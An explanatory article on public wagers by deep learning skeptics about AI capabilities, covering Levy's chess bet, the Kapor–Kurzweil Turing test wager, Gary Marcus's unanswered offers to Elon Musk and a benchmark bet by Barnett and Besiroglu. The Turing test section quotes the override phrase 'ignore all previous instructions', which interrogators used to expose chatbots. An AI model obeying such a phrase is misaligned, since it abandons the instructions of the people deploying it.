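# Public bets by deep learning skeptics on what AI will be able to do

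## Deep learning's skeptics, and how a bet tests a forecast

Since 2022, several people who doubt that current methods in artificial intelligence (AI) will soon match human ability have offered or accepted public bets that AI will still be unable to do a specific task on a set date. The tasks include following the plot of a film and writing a long program without bugs. The best known of these people is Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, to a bet on five tests of general intelligence, but Musk never accepted. In December 2024 Marcus made a bet on ten tasks, at odds of 10:1, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. It comes due at the end of 2027. Here, a skeptic is anyone who bet or offered to bet that AI would not reach a named capability by a set date, whatever else they think about AI.

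### What the skeptics doubt

The method in dispute is deep learning, which means training large artificial neural networks on data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions of them in the larger systems. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained this way on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers usually train the model further using feedback on its answers.

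These systems have improved largely because developers made the networks bigger and gave them more data and computing power. The skeptics' central objection is that this approach works for common cases and breaks down on rare ones. Marcus called this the long tail problem in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, the open letter that carried his 2022 challenge. A system that learns from examples handles everyday situations well because it has many examples of them, but there are very many kinds of unusual situation, and it has few or no examples of each. People get by because they can reason from incomplete information. On this view, a system that relies more on data than on reasoning cannot do the same, and anyone who watches it only in ordinary conditions will overestimate it. His running example was the driverless car, which does fine in clear weather in Palo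 Alto and much less well in snow. He also cited a Tesla in "summon" mode that had driven into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport.

Marcus concluded that deep learning alone was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system that can handle many kinds of problem and is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person. He reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and not a skeptic, was happy with this definition. Other definitions of AGI differ, which is one reason each bet needs its own test.

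Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and his books include *The Algebraic Mind* and *Rebooting AI*. Though known as a critic, he wrote in a 2018 article that the field need not abandon deep learning but should treat it as one tool among many, like a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and wrenches. He does not regard rare cases as unsolvable, but he argued in 2022 that the field would have to invent other techniques and bring them into production, and that the seven years to 2029 might well be too few.

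In early 2026, an essay in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are poor evidence of reliability in new situations. They pointed to medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which would be odd if the models reasoned as a doctor would, and that became unstable under small changes in the data. They also cited an experiment in which LLMs often matched human raters on the reliability of news sources but stayed confident where evidence was thin or conflicting and the humans held back. They further objected that LLMs can hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements or invented sources as fact. Their evidence that AI can reliably do only a small share of workplace tasks is weaker, because the studies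 date from 2023, several generations of models ago.

When the argument about rare cases is stated only in general terms, it is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it. A failure can be explained by saying the case was rare, and a success by saying the training data must have covered it. To find out whether the skeptics are right, we need to know which abilities they mean, how reliable the system must be, and by when.

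### What a bet adds to a prediction

A bet makes people specify those details. It has a closing date, resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide who wins), and a judge, who may be a third party or the two bettors themselves if they can agree. The loser also has to give something up. When the magazine *Wired* introduced Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) complained in *Wanna Bet?* that most people who make pronouncements about the future have nothing at stake, and that nobody goes back to check what they said. Kevin Kelly, who founded the site with Stewart Brand, wrote alongside them that his own $1,000 bet on whether civilization would collapse by 2020 had made both bettors refine their beliefs because their reputations were at stake.

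The odds matter too, because they put a number on how sure a bettor has to be. Suppose someone risks L to win W and has a probability p of winning. The expected gain is p × W − (1 − p) × L, which comes to zero when

p = L / (L + W).

A person who risks $300 to win $100 has a break-even probability of 300/400, or 75%, and should decline the bet if they think their chances are lower. The opponent, who risks $100 to win $300, breaks even at 25%. Both can think the bet is a good one only if the first person puts their own chance of winning above 75% and the opponent puts that person's chance below 75%.

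Accepting a bet shows the minimum confidence someone has in their forecast, but not how much more confident they might be. Long Bets allows only even odds, so a bet there shows only that the bettor thinks they are more likely than not to win. Even that minimum can mislead, because it assumes the bettor cares about the money. Some care more about the publicity, or can easily afford to lose the stake.

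A bet on AI can be settled by a measurement, such as a benchmark score or the result of a chess match, or by the judgment of a person or panel, such as whether a system "understands" a novel. Measured criteria are hard to dispute, but they may turn out not to reflect the ability the bettors had in mind. Judged criteria can stay closer to that ability, but the outcome then depends a good deal on who the judges are and how strict they are. Most bets on AI mix the two, often through words such as "reliably" or "competent" that look measurable but take judgment to apply.

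It also matters whether anyone took the other side. An offer is a public challenge that nobody has accepted, such as the one Marcus made to Musk. It is evidence about the person who made it, who also chose the odds and criteria. The other person's silence is much harder to interpret, since they may fear losing, dislike the terms or never have thought about it. A bet has two named parties and agreed terms, and the loser can concede, sometimes before the deadline.

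### David Levy and the chess programs

Public bets on AI are much older than deep learning. In August 1968 David Levy, then the chess champion of Scotland, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy told him that a program would beat him within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong. According to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982), their host Donald Michie, also an AI researcher, immediately took half of McCarthy's side. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled that he was earning £895 a year at the time and was "absolutely certain" of winning, a degree of confidence that his stake alone could not have shown.

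Seymour Papert, another AI pioneer, wanted to bet on five years, but Levy thought that unfair to Papert and accepted a £250 bet from him on the original ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped write a chess program, bet another £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250, and nobody drew up a document.

Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978, in a six-game match against Chess 4.7, a program by David Slate and Larry Atkin that ran on a powerful computer in Minneapolis. The program searched only several moves ahead, so Levy watched for short-range tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose lay beyond its search. He drew the first game after nearly losing it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical chess to see what would happen, and lost. He won the fifth, which gave him the match by 3.5 to 1.5 with a game to spare. McCarthy sent a check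 and a gracious letter, in which he wrote that he had expected Levy to lose to an intelligent program and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force, the examination of huge numbers of positions. Michie and Papert also paid, but Kozdrowicki never did.

Levy then won a second bet, $1,000 over five years, against the computer scientist Dan McCracken. By 1984 he could see the programs catching up and stopped betting. He left a standing offer of $5,000, most of it from *Omni* magazine, for the first team whose program beat him in a match. Deep Thought beat him four games to nil in 1989, the score he had predicted. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

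Levy's forecast held for the ten years of the bet and for eleven more. But his win was not evidence that programs would never beat him, because a bet with a deadline tests how soon something will happen. The chess result also did not settle McCarthy's question of whether a machine could play intelligently, since the programs that eventually won used the method he had called dumb.

### Kapor, Kurzweil and the Turing test

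In 2002, in one of the first wagers on the site Long Bets, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Baer and colleagues gave the stake as $10,000, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) put the total at $20,000, which implies $10,000 a side. The site holds the money in an investment account and will give it to the winner's chosen charity, which is the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

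Kurzweil expected engineers to work out the principles of the human brain, build something similar and then educate it very quickly. Kapor thought that a computer without the human experience of having a body and a past could not fool "a smart judge probing its ability to communicate about the quintessentially human".

Turing left many details of his test open, so the bettors had to write their own rules, which appear in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each bettor and a third whom those two choose. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the four candidates, the computer and the three foils, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent a life story.

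To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils. The ranking keeps a computer from passing just because the judges called everyone human. Even a machine that the judges could not tell from a person would meet the ranking requirement only somewhat more than half the time, since by chance it would often rank behind two of the people. A session therefore consists of at least three trials, though the general rules don't specify how to combine their results. Sessions can take place before 2029, and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by the end of that year.

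The first well-known claim that a machine had passed the Turing test came in June 2014, for a chatbot named Eugene Goostman. Kurzweil stood to gain from the claim, but he told Business Insider that he had not won the bet (*Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet*, 2014).

LLMs have since produced much stronger results. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. They analyzed 1,023 games with two groups, undergraduates and paid online participants. When the prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Without that persona, the figures fell to 36%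 and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

A second experiment used 15-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. In the newsletter Popular AI, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) gives the results from 396 games: 59% for GPT-5, 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5's lead over 50% was only marginally significant. GPT-5 and Llama could still imitate people in the longer games, but neither experiment came close to the conditions of the bet.

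| | Kapor and Kurzweil's rules | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes, with both partners at once |
| Judges | Three people whom the committee selects | Undergraduates and paid online participants |
| Human rivals | Three | One |
| Verdict | Human or machine for each candidate, then a ranking of all four | A choice between two partners |
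| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three humans | Interrogators do no better than chance |

The largest gaps are in time and in the skill of the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one of their participants mistook the LLM for the human. The researchers called earlier claims of a pass premature. Their result is hard to compare with later ones because the model, the prompt and the length of the game may all have affected the results. Jones and Bergen note that judges identified older models more than 90% of the time in the three-party format.

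Their transcripts also bear on Kapor's argument. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to catch the machine, probably because its training text is full of people describing being in love or feeling the wind on their face. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, or tried to override the model's instructions with lines like "ignore all previous instructions". Few interrogators tried either, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges whom Kapor's side had helped choose, with two hours for each candidate, would surely press harder. So Kapor's argument from lived experience looks weak, but his argument that a smart judge could catch the machine is still untested.

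A pass may not show intelligence. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and Quattrociocchi and colleagues count it among the benchmarks that a system can game. The wager depends on what three judges decide, not on whether they are detecting intelligence, and the deadline is still three years off. On Metaculus, a site where many people put probabilities on questions with written resolution criteria, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) has stood at 85% for a pass under this bet's rules, with 524 forecasters. At even odds Kurzweil needs only a 50% chance of winning to break even, so if the forecasters are right, his $10,000 stake has an expected gain of $7,000 for his charity.

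## Gary Marcus's unanswered offers to Elon Musk, 2022 to 2026

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Kurzweil's deadline. Musk didn't define AGI or name a test for it. Marcus offered on Twitter to bet against him and got no reply. The day after Musk's statement, Marcus published his open letter, which proposed a stake of $100,000 and five tests.

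### From $100,000 to $500,000

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested that the two men use Long Bets, the site that holds Kapor and Kurzweil's stakes. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology and business, was the first to match Marcus's $100,000, and others' pledges raised the total to $500,000 within days. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, wrote that Kevin Kelly then offered to host the bet next to Kapor and Kurzweil's, and that the organizers of the World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate. Ben Goertzel, who had worked on AGI for decades and did not share Marcus's pessimism about it, wrote that the tests would signify real progress. On June 7 Marcus added a note to his letter saying that Musk had not replied after a week.

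Besides the argument about rare cases, Marcus cited Musk's past forecasts as a reason he expected to win. Musk had said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he had repeated the forecast almost every year since. Marcus also thought intelligence was too broad for one method. He considered deep learning decent at recognizing objects but much worse at planning or understanding language, and he had used the same pie chart to make this point for about five years because so little had changed.

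His other reason was that large neural networks are hard to debug. A programmer can trace a bug in ordinary software to a line of code, but nobody fully understands how a large neural network produces its output. Developers who find a fault mostly collect more data, add layers and train again, and fixing one problem often creates another. Marcus did not believe the field could reach AGI without a better way to build complex systems. Developers have since made a great deal of progress with much the same trial and error, so this argument looks weaker now than in 2022, at least for tasks done on a computer.

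The letter did not settle all the terms of the bet. It ended with an invitation to agree on ground rules and named no judge. It also did not specify whether "in 2029" meant by the start or the end of that year. Kapor and Kurzweil, by contrast, had agreed how many hours each judge would spend with each candidate. Marcus stated no odds, but equal stakes imply even odds, so the offer shows only that he thought it more likely than not that AI would pass at most two of his tests. He was probably much more confident than that, since he told VentureBeat (2022) that things "might change in fifty or even twenty years".

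Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise should admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. But Musk could have believed that AGI would arrive by 2029 and still have ignored the offer because he thought these five tests were a poor measure of it. Accepting wouldn't have shown much confidence either, because the money meant so little to him. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) pointed out that he could lose that sum every day for the rest of his life and still have a fortune. Marcus also wanted a public debate, and told VentureBeat that he would welcome one even if nobody put money on it.

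### Five tests, three to win

Marcus adapted the tests from something he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. He arranged them from the easiest for most people to those that need a lot of expertise, and predicted that in 2029 AI would not be able to do any of the following:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them. Marcus had proposed this "comprehension challenge" in *The New Yorker* in 2014.
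2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations. The answers have to go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking with a user who is not an expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries does not count.
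5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and turn them into formal proofs, which are proofs in a symbolic language, such as Lean, that a computer can check step by step.

Musk wins if AI passes at least three. Otherwise Marcus wins, because he argues that one or two successes would not show that anyone had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. The system need not come from one of Musk's companies, since Marcus wrote "you (or anyone else)" in the letter.

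The threshold is more generous to Musk than it may look, because two of the tests can fail. But a system that exists only as software can't cook, and that uses up one of the two failures before anyone has run a test. How much this costs Musk's side depends on how closely the other four are linked. Suppose each of them had a 70% chance of falling by the deadline, independently of the rest. The chance that at least three of the four would fall is then

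4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 65%.

If the kitchen test also had a 70% chance and the five tests were independent, AI would pass at least three of them about 84% of the time. The tests are surely not independent, though, because a better general model would help with all the on-screen tests. If AI either passed all five or failed all five, the chance would be 70% with or without the kitchen test. The 70% is only an illustration, but including the kitchen test makes the bet harder for Musk mainly if some abilities arrive well before others, as Marcus expected.

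### One system or several

In June 2024 Marcus clarified that AI had to pass the three tests "with a single system", since "three separate systems would obviously not count as general". The terms that The Next Web reprinted in June 2022 did not include this condition.

Marcus can reasonably argue that he was only spelling out what he had meant. The bet was about general intelligence, and in his letter he defined AGI as "any intelligence" that is flexible and general, which suggests a single system with many abilities. A film describer, a theorem translator and a cooking robot from three different companies would not together make a general intelligence.

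Marcus wrote in 2022 that "AI" would not be able to do these things, and that Musk would win if he or anyone else beat three of them. Someone who accepted those terms could fairly have claimed victory with three separate programs. The new condition, that a single system must pass three tests, can only help Marcus, because it rules out that kind of win and gives his opponent no new way to win. The clarification fits the purpose of the bet and tightens its wording, and it harmed nobody because nobody had accepted. In an agreed bet, Marcus would have needed his opponent's consent.

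The condition also leaves a judge to decide what counts as a single system. A language model may hand a calculation to another program or check a proof with separate software. A household robot might use one network to decide what to cook and another to move its arms. People use tools too, so a strict rule against outside programs would be odd, but a loose rule would let a company put three specialized systems behind one chat window and call them a single system. The question would matter much less if the same general model could handle the film, the novel and either the code or the proofs.

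### What readers objected to

Many of the comments under the letter were about the criteria. One reader thought Marcus had a good chance of winning even if AGI existed by 2029, since it might arrive before anyone had built a robot dexterous enough to cook. The same reader asked whether the AI had to write its 10,000 lines of code in one go, without testing and fixing them. The reader argued that no human programmer could do that, so a machine far better than any of them might still fail.

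This objection is strong when applied to the code test. Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to a person's, and people write programs with bugs and then fix them. His wording allows the system to work "by interactions with a non-expert user", which seems to leave room for revision, but "bug-free" is still a standard few professional teams would claim to meet. A fairer test would have required code with no more bugs than a good human team leaves in a program of that length.

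The reader did accept the film, novel and proof tests, provided that the bettors could agree on how to apply them. Musk needs three tests to win, so someone who took his side and regarded the kitchen and code tests as unfair could still win, but only if AI passed all three of the others.

The proof test is hard to judge because a published proof often leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, so an ordinary-language text may not determine a single formal proof. The letter does not specify whether the machine would get credit for a valid proof of the same theorem by a somewhat different route. The word "arbitrary" also makes the test very demanding. Another commenter pointed out that some published proofs are beyond anyone alive, and taken literally, the word would let Marcus win if the machine failed on one obscure paper. Surely he did not mean that, but the bettors would need to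 agree on a sample of proofs and a pass mark.

Other readers compared the tests with what ordinary people can do. One asked whether an average person could pass three of the five. Another thought that hardly anyone could cook decently in a random kitchen, and that Marcus was describing superhuman intelligence. That goes too far, since plenty of people can follow a film, discuss a novel and make dinner in a friend's house, which would pass three of the tests. An ordinary person is much less likely to pass the code or proof test, so a machine that passed three would probably pass a different three. Marcus's 2024 clarification rules out combining the abilities of several systems, so it is right to compare the machine with one person.

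A few commenters thought some of the tests were too easy. One argued that a program could summarize a film or a book using language-processing techniques, without general intelligence. A self-published novelist thought AI was fairly likely to pass the film and novel tests by 2029, but felt that the cooking, code and proof tests were much harder, while admitting to knowing much less about those fields. A reader who came back to the letter after Google released Gemini 1.5, a model that could take in very long texts, thought AI had already passed the film and novel tests, which would mean Musk's side needed only one more.

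Another commenter was certain that AGI would arrive by 2029, but through techniques that deep learning had crowded out. In that case, Marcus would lose his money, but his view that deep learning alone was not enough would look stronger. The five tests measure what AI can do, regardless of how it does it, so a win for Musk would not by itself refute Marcus's theory. A win for Marcus would not confirm it either, since a deep learning system might pass the tests in 2031.

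### A cook in a strange kitchen

The kitchen test is the only one of the five that needs a body. Marcus based it on a suggestion by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, that a truly intelligent machine should be able to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Cooking a meal there is much harder, because the robot has to find the pans, work out an unfamiliar stove, handle soft and slippery things, notice that the onions are burning and keep the knife away from a child who wanders in. The kitchen must also be "arbitrary", so a robot arm bolted to the ceiling of a specially equipped kitchen would not pass, but a machine on wheels could.

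Marcus argued in his letter that a robot for the home needs far more general intelligence than a self-driving car, because roads follow similar standards from one town to the next, while every home is different and has its own dangers. He told The Next Web that dozens of very hard problems remained, from controlling movement to understanding what people want and planning how to do it safely, and that he did not expect truly general-purpose humanoid robots to arrive at scale "this decade". Tesla had already announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, with a video of a person in a bodysuit playing the robot.

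Manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *5 Wild Tech Predictions Elon Musk Says Will Reshape The World*. Musk expects well over a billion within ten years. Even a billion would require an average of 100 million a year, about 2,600 times the present annual rate. Shipments don't show what a robot can do, since a company could sell few robots because they are expensive rather than because they are clumsy.

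In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus quoted Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, as saying that no deployed humanoid robot was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human" and that the rate of improvement was tiny. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in November that robots still could not match what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions.

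This evidence is indirect. Brooks was talking about productivity across all kinds of work, LeCun was arguing with Musk on social media, and both have long thought that others underestimate how hard the physical world is for machines. Neither was reporting a trial in which a robot cooked in a stranger's kitchen, as the bet would require. Some laboratory robots may well be more capable than any deployed one. Still, a machine that does less than a hundredth of a person's work is very far from being a competent cook, and the deadline is three years away. Of the five tests, this one looks the safest for Marcus.

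Musk has sometimes treated physical work separately. In August 2026 he limited a forecast to digital tasks, those that don't involve "shaping atoms", so it didn't cover most of a cook's work.

### The million-dollar offers

By 2024 Musk was predicting earlier dates. In April he said in a live conversation on X (formerly Twitter) that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He reasoned that the computer hardware devoted to AI was growing about tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that software was also improving.

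Marcus offered on X to bet against Musk's forecast, and Gizmodo put the stake at $1 million. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, offered to raise it to $10 million. Marcus then addressed Musk in another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and asked whether he would take the bet. He set aside Musk's further forecast that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, because he did not understand what it meant. One reader joked that he would go in for $50 million, as long as it was venture capitalists' money and not his own. The joke was fair, since making a large offer costs nothing when nobody accepts it.

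The bet would have been hard to settle because the new letter set no tests for "smarter than any one human". In 2024 computers could already beat any person at chess but were worse than people at tasks such as clearing a table. Musk's later statements suggest that he would not have won the $10 million anyway, though he may not mean the same thing by "AGI" and "smarter than any one human". When Logan Kilpatrick, who worked on AI products at Google, asked him in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, Musk said "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported that in late 2025 he was saying his company xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026. These predictions suggest that he did not think AGI had arrived yet.

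Musk made his next forecast on August 31, 2026, while discussing with Guillermo Rauch, the head of the software company Vercel, whether AI agents could now find and exploit serious security flaws on their own. Rauch remarked that people were running out of things to say AI could not do. Musk replied that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (Raj 2026, *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*).

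Marcus objected that Musk had quietly pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. He wrote that people can usually avoid making things up and that the best of them can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. He added that he had offered Musk a million dollars in 2024 and again this time, and that Musk had not responded to either offer.

| Musk's forecast | Due | Marcus's offer | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
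| May 2022: would be surprised not to see AGI | 2029 | $100,000, then $500,000 with other backers | Three of five named tests |
| April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | $1 million, or $10 million with Hankejh | No tests in the open letter |
| August 2026: AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | $1 million | No tests in Marcus's account |

Marcus's later offers had higher stakes but less detailed criteria, and only the 2022 offer, the smallest, had criteria specific enough to be of much use to a judge. The wording of Musk's 2026 forecast would also heavily favor Marcus if he bet against it. "Anything" covers every digital task, so Marcus would need to find only one at which people still did as well as machines at the end of 2027. Under the 2022 terms, Musk could lose two of the five tests and still win. Musk could therefore sensibly refuse to bet on "anything"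 even if he believed that AI would by then outdo people at nearly all digital work, but in that case he had claimed more than he was willing to bet on.

On September 1, 2026, the day before Marcus's post, Musk told a G20 meeting that a billion humanoid robots in ten years was a conservative estimate that he would "put serious money betting on". Later that month, he responded to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had reposted his own 2021 forecast that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative and said that AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to a Russian report, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026). That would presumably include physical tasks such as cooking as well as digital ones.

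News coverage up to the end of November 2026 shows no reply from Musk to Marcus. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem connected with prime numbers. Two days later Musk wrote on X that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. He did not say which model he meant or offer evidence beyond the general excitement. The post prompted LeCun's complaint about cars and robots. Marcus's offers had all been about when AI would reach a certain level. If Musk thinks it already has, their disagreement is no longer about a date, and they would have to agree on a test before they could bet.

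## Bets on benchmarks, image generation and exams, 2022 to 2025

While Musk ignored Marcus, other people who doubted that AI would advance quickly got others to accept smaller bets. Three of these bets had narrower criteria than Marcus's five tests. The first depended on benchmark scores and a few other measurable events, the second on five AI-generated pictures, and the third on six economics exams. The skeptics have conceded the first two. In the third, the skeptic wrote within three months that he would probably lose, but he kept the bet open.

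### Seven events by 2026

In April 2022 a writer on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, put the chance above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected AGI soon. At even odds, they would bet that no more than one of seven events would happen by January 1, 2026. Alternatively, at 3:1 in their favor, they would bet that no more than one would happen by January 1, 2030. The events were:

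1. A model, or several models working together, scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.
2. A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with $1 billion worth of hardware at cloud-computing prices. Work on driverless cars does not count.
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, without a calculator or any software that runs code.
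4. AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises. It gets one try at each, and its code must pass every test.
5. AI shows that it can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, on questions that were not in its training data.
6. A robot washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet. It must make errors less than 1% of the time and take less than 120% as long as a person.
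7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, counting the mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent.

The pair also ruled out any benchmark result from a model that had trained on the test questions. If the bettors disagreed about whether a robot met the conditions, they would email the paper or video's first author to ask.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against the pair's $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett and Besiroglu needed a 50% chance of winning to break even on the 2026 bet and a 25% chance on the 2030 bet. Barnett wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 bet but had taken it because his chances were better than 25%. If he also thought he would probably win the 2026 bet, he must have expected the second event between the start of 2026 and the start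 of 2030.

Many readers thought the offer didn't match the post's claim. The post had put the chance that danger was near at "more than 30%", but Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% confident, so a reader could agree with the post and still decline. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should have given them a much higher one, and that he had also offered even odds on 2026. This seems a reasonable answer for the benchmarks but a weak one for the dishwashing and driving tasks because, as several readers pointed out, an AI could be very dangerous without being able to control a robot or a car.

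Others objected that winnings paid after a catastrophe are of little use to someone who expects one, and that tying up $1,500 for eight years to win $500 is a poor investment even for someone who expects the world to survive. One reader suggested copying a bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Caplan, who doubted that the world would end, had paid Yudkowsky in advance.

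Other readers argued that Barnett and Besiroglu had short AI timelines themselves if they would accept only even odds that AI wouldn't win an Olympiad gold medal or score above 90% on MATH within four years. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Another reader, who worked with robots, predicted that six of the seven events would not happen even by 2030, and thought that only the billion-dollar training run might.

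### Why Barnett and Besiroglu conceded early

Within months, Google announced a model that did far better on MATH, and Barnett lowered his chances of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These were the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate both bets now had an expected value of zero.

Barnett said he had learned more about the test than about the model. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult, and he read the problems only after the Google result. Many were simple exercises, and an ordinary algebra program could solve some of them. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an already old OpenAI model, because nobody had trained anything larger on the problems. One of his opponents offered a second bet with a harder test in place of MATH. Barnett declined and blamed his own carelessness in drafting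 the first bet.

His broader views had also changed by December 2022. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had convinced him that long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier than he had thought. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training. His median date for AI that transforms the world economy was now 2047, and he thought the most likely date was around 2035. He defined this transformation as growth in world output above 30% a year or something comparable. He thought AI could become general and dangerous well before that.

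Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the bet still had almost three years to run. He thought he might still win on a technicality but did not find that possibility interesting. Besiroglu conceded on December 23. One of the winners accepted the early payment but reserved the right to undo it if things turned out unexpectedly well for humanity.

In his retrospective, a comment under Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, Barnett went through the events one at a time:

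- **MMLU:** Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing alone earns 25%.
- **Training run:** The computing power used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months. Three and a half more years of that would have lost him this event.
- **MATH:** About 80% of the problems needed no real mathematical insight.
- **APPS:** DeepMind had shown that incorrect programs could pass all the tests, which he had missed.
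- **Olympiad:** The researcher whose criteria he had borrowed, Paul Christiano, may have exaggerated how hard a gold medal is.
- **Dishes:** He still suspected that he and Besiroglu had been right.
- **Tesla:** Most people drive more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so the distance was shorter than he had realized.

Barnett was shocked at how poor his reasoning had been on almost every benchmark. A reader wondered why so few of the forum's many believers in short timelines had accepted such favorable terms, and whether they believed what they said. Barnett thought most of them, like him, had not looked at the benchmarks closely enough to see how weak they were.

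Barnett and Besiroglu based their concession on a forecast, since it was not clear in March 2023 that any of the seven events had happened yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the event required more than 80% on each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had met that requirement.

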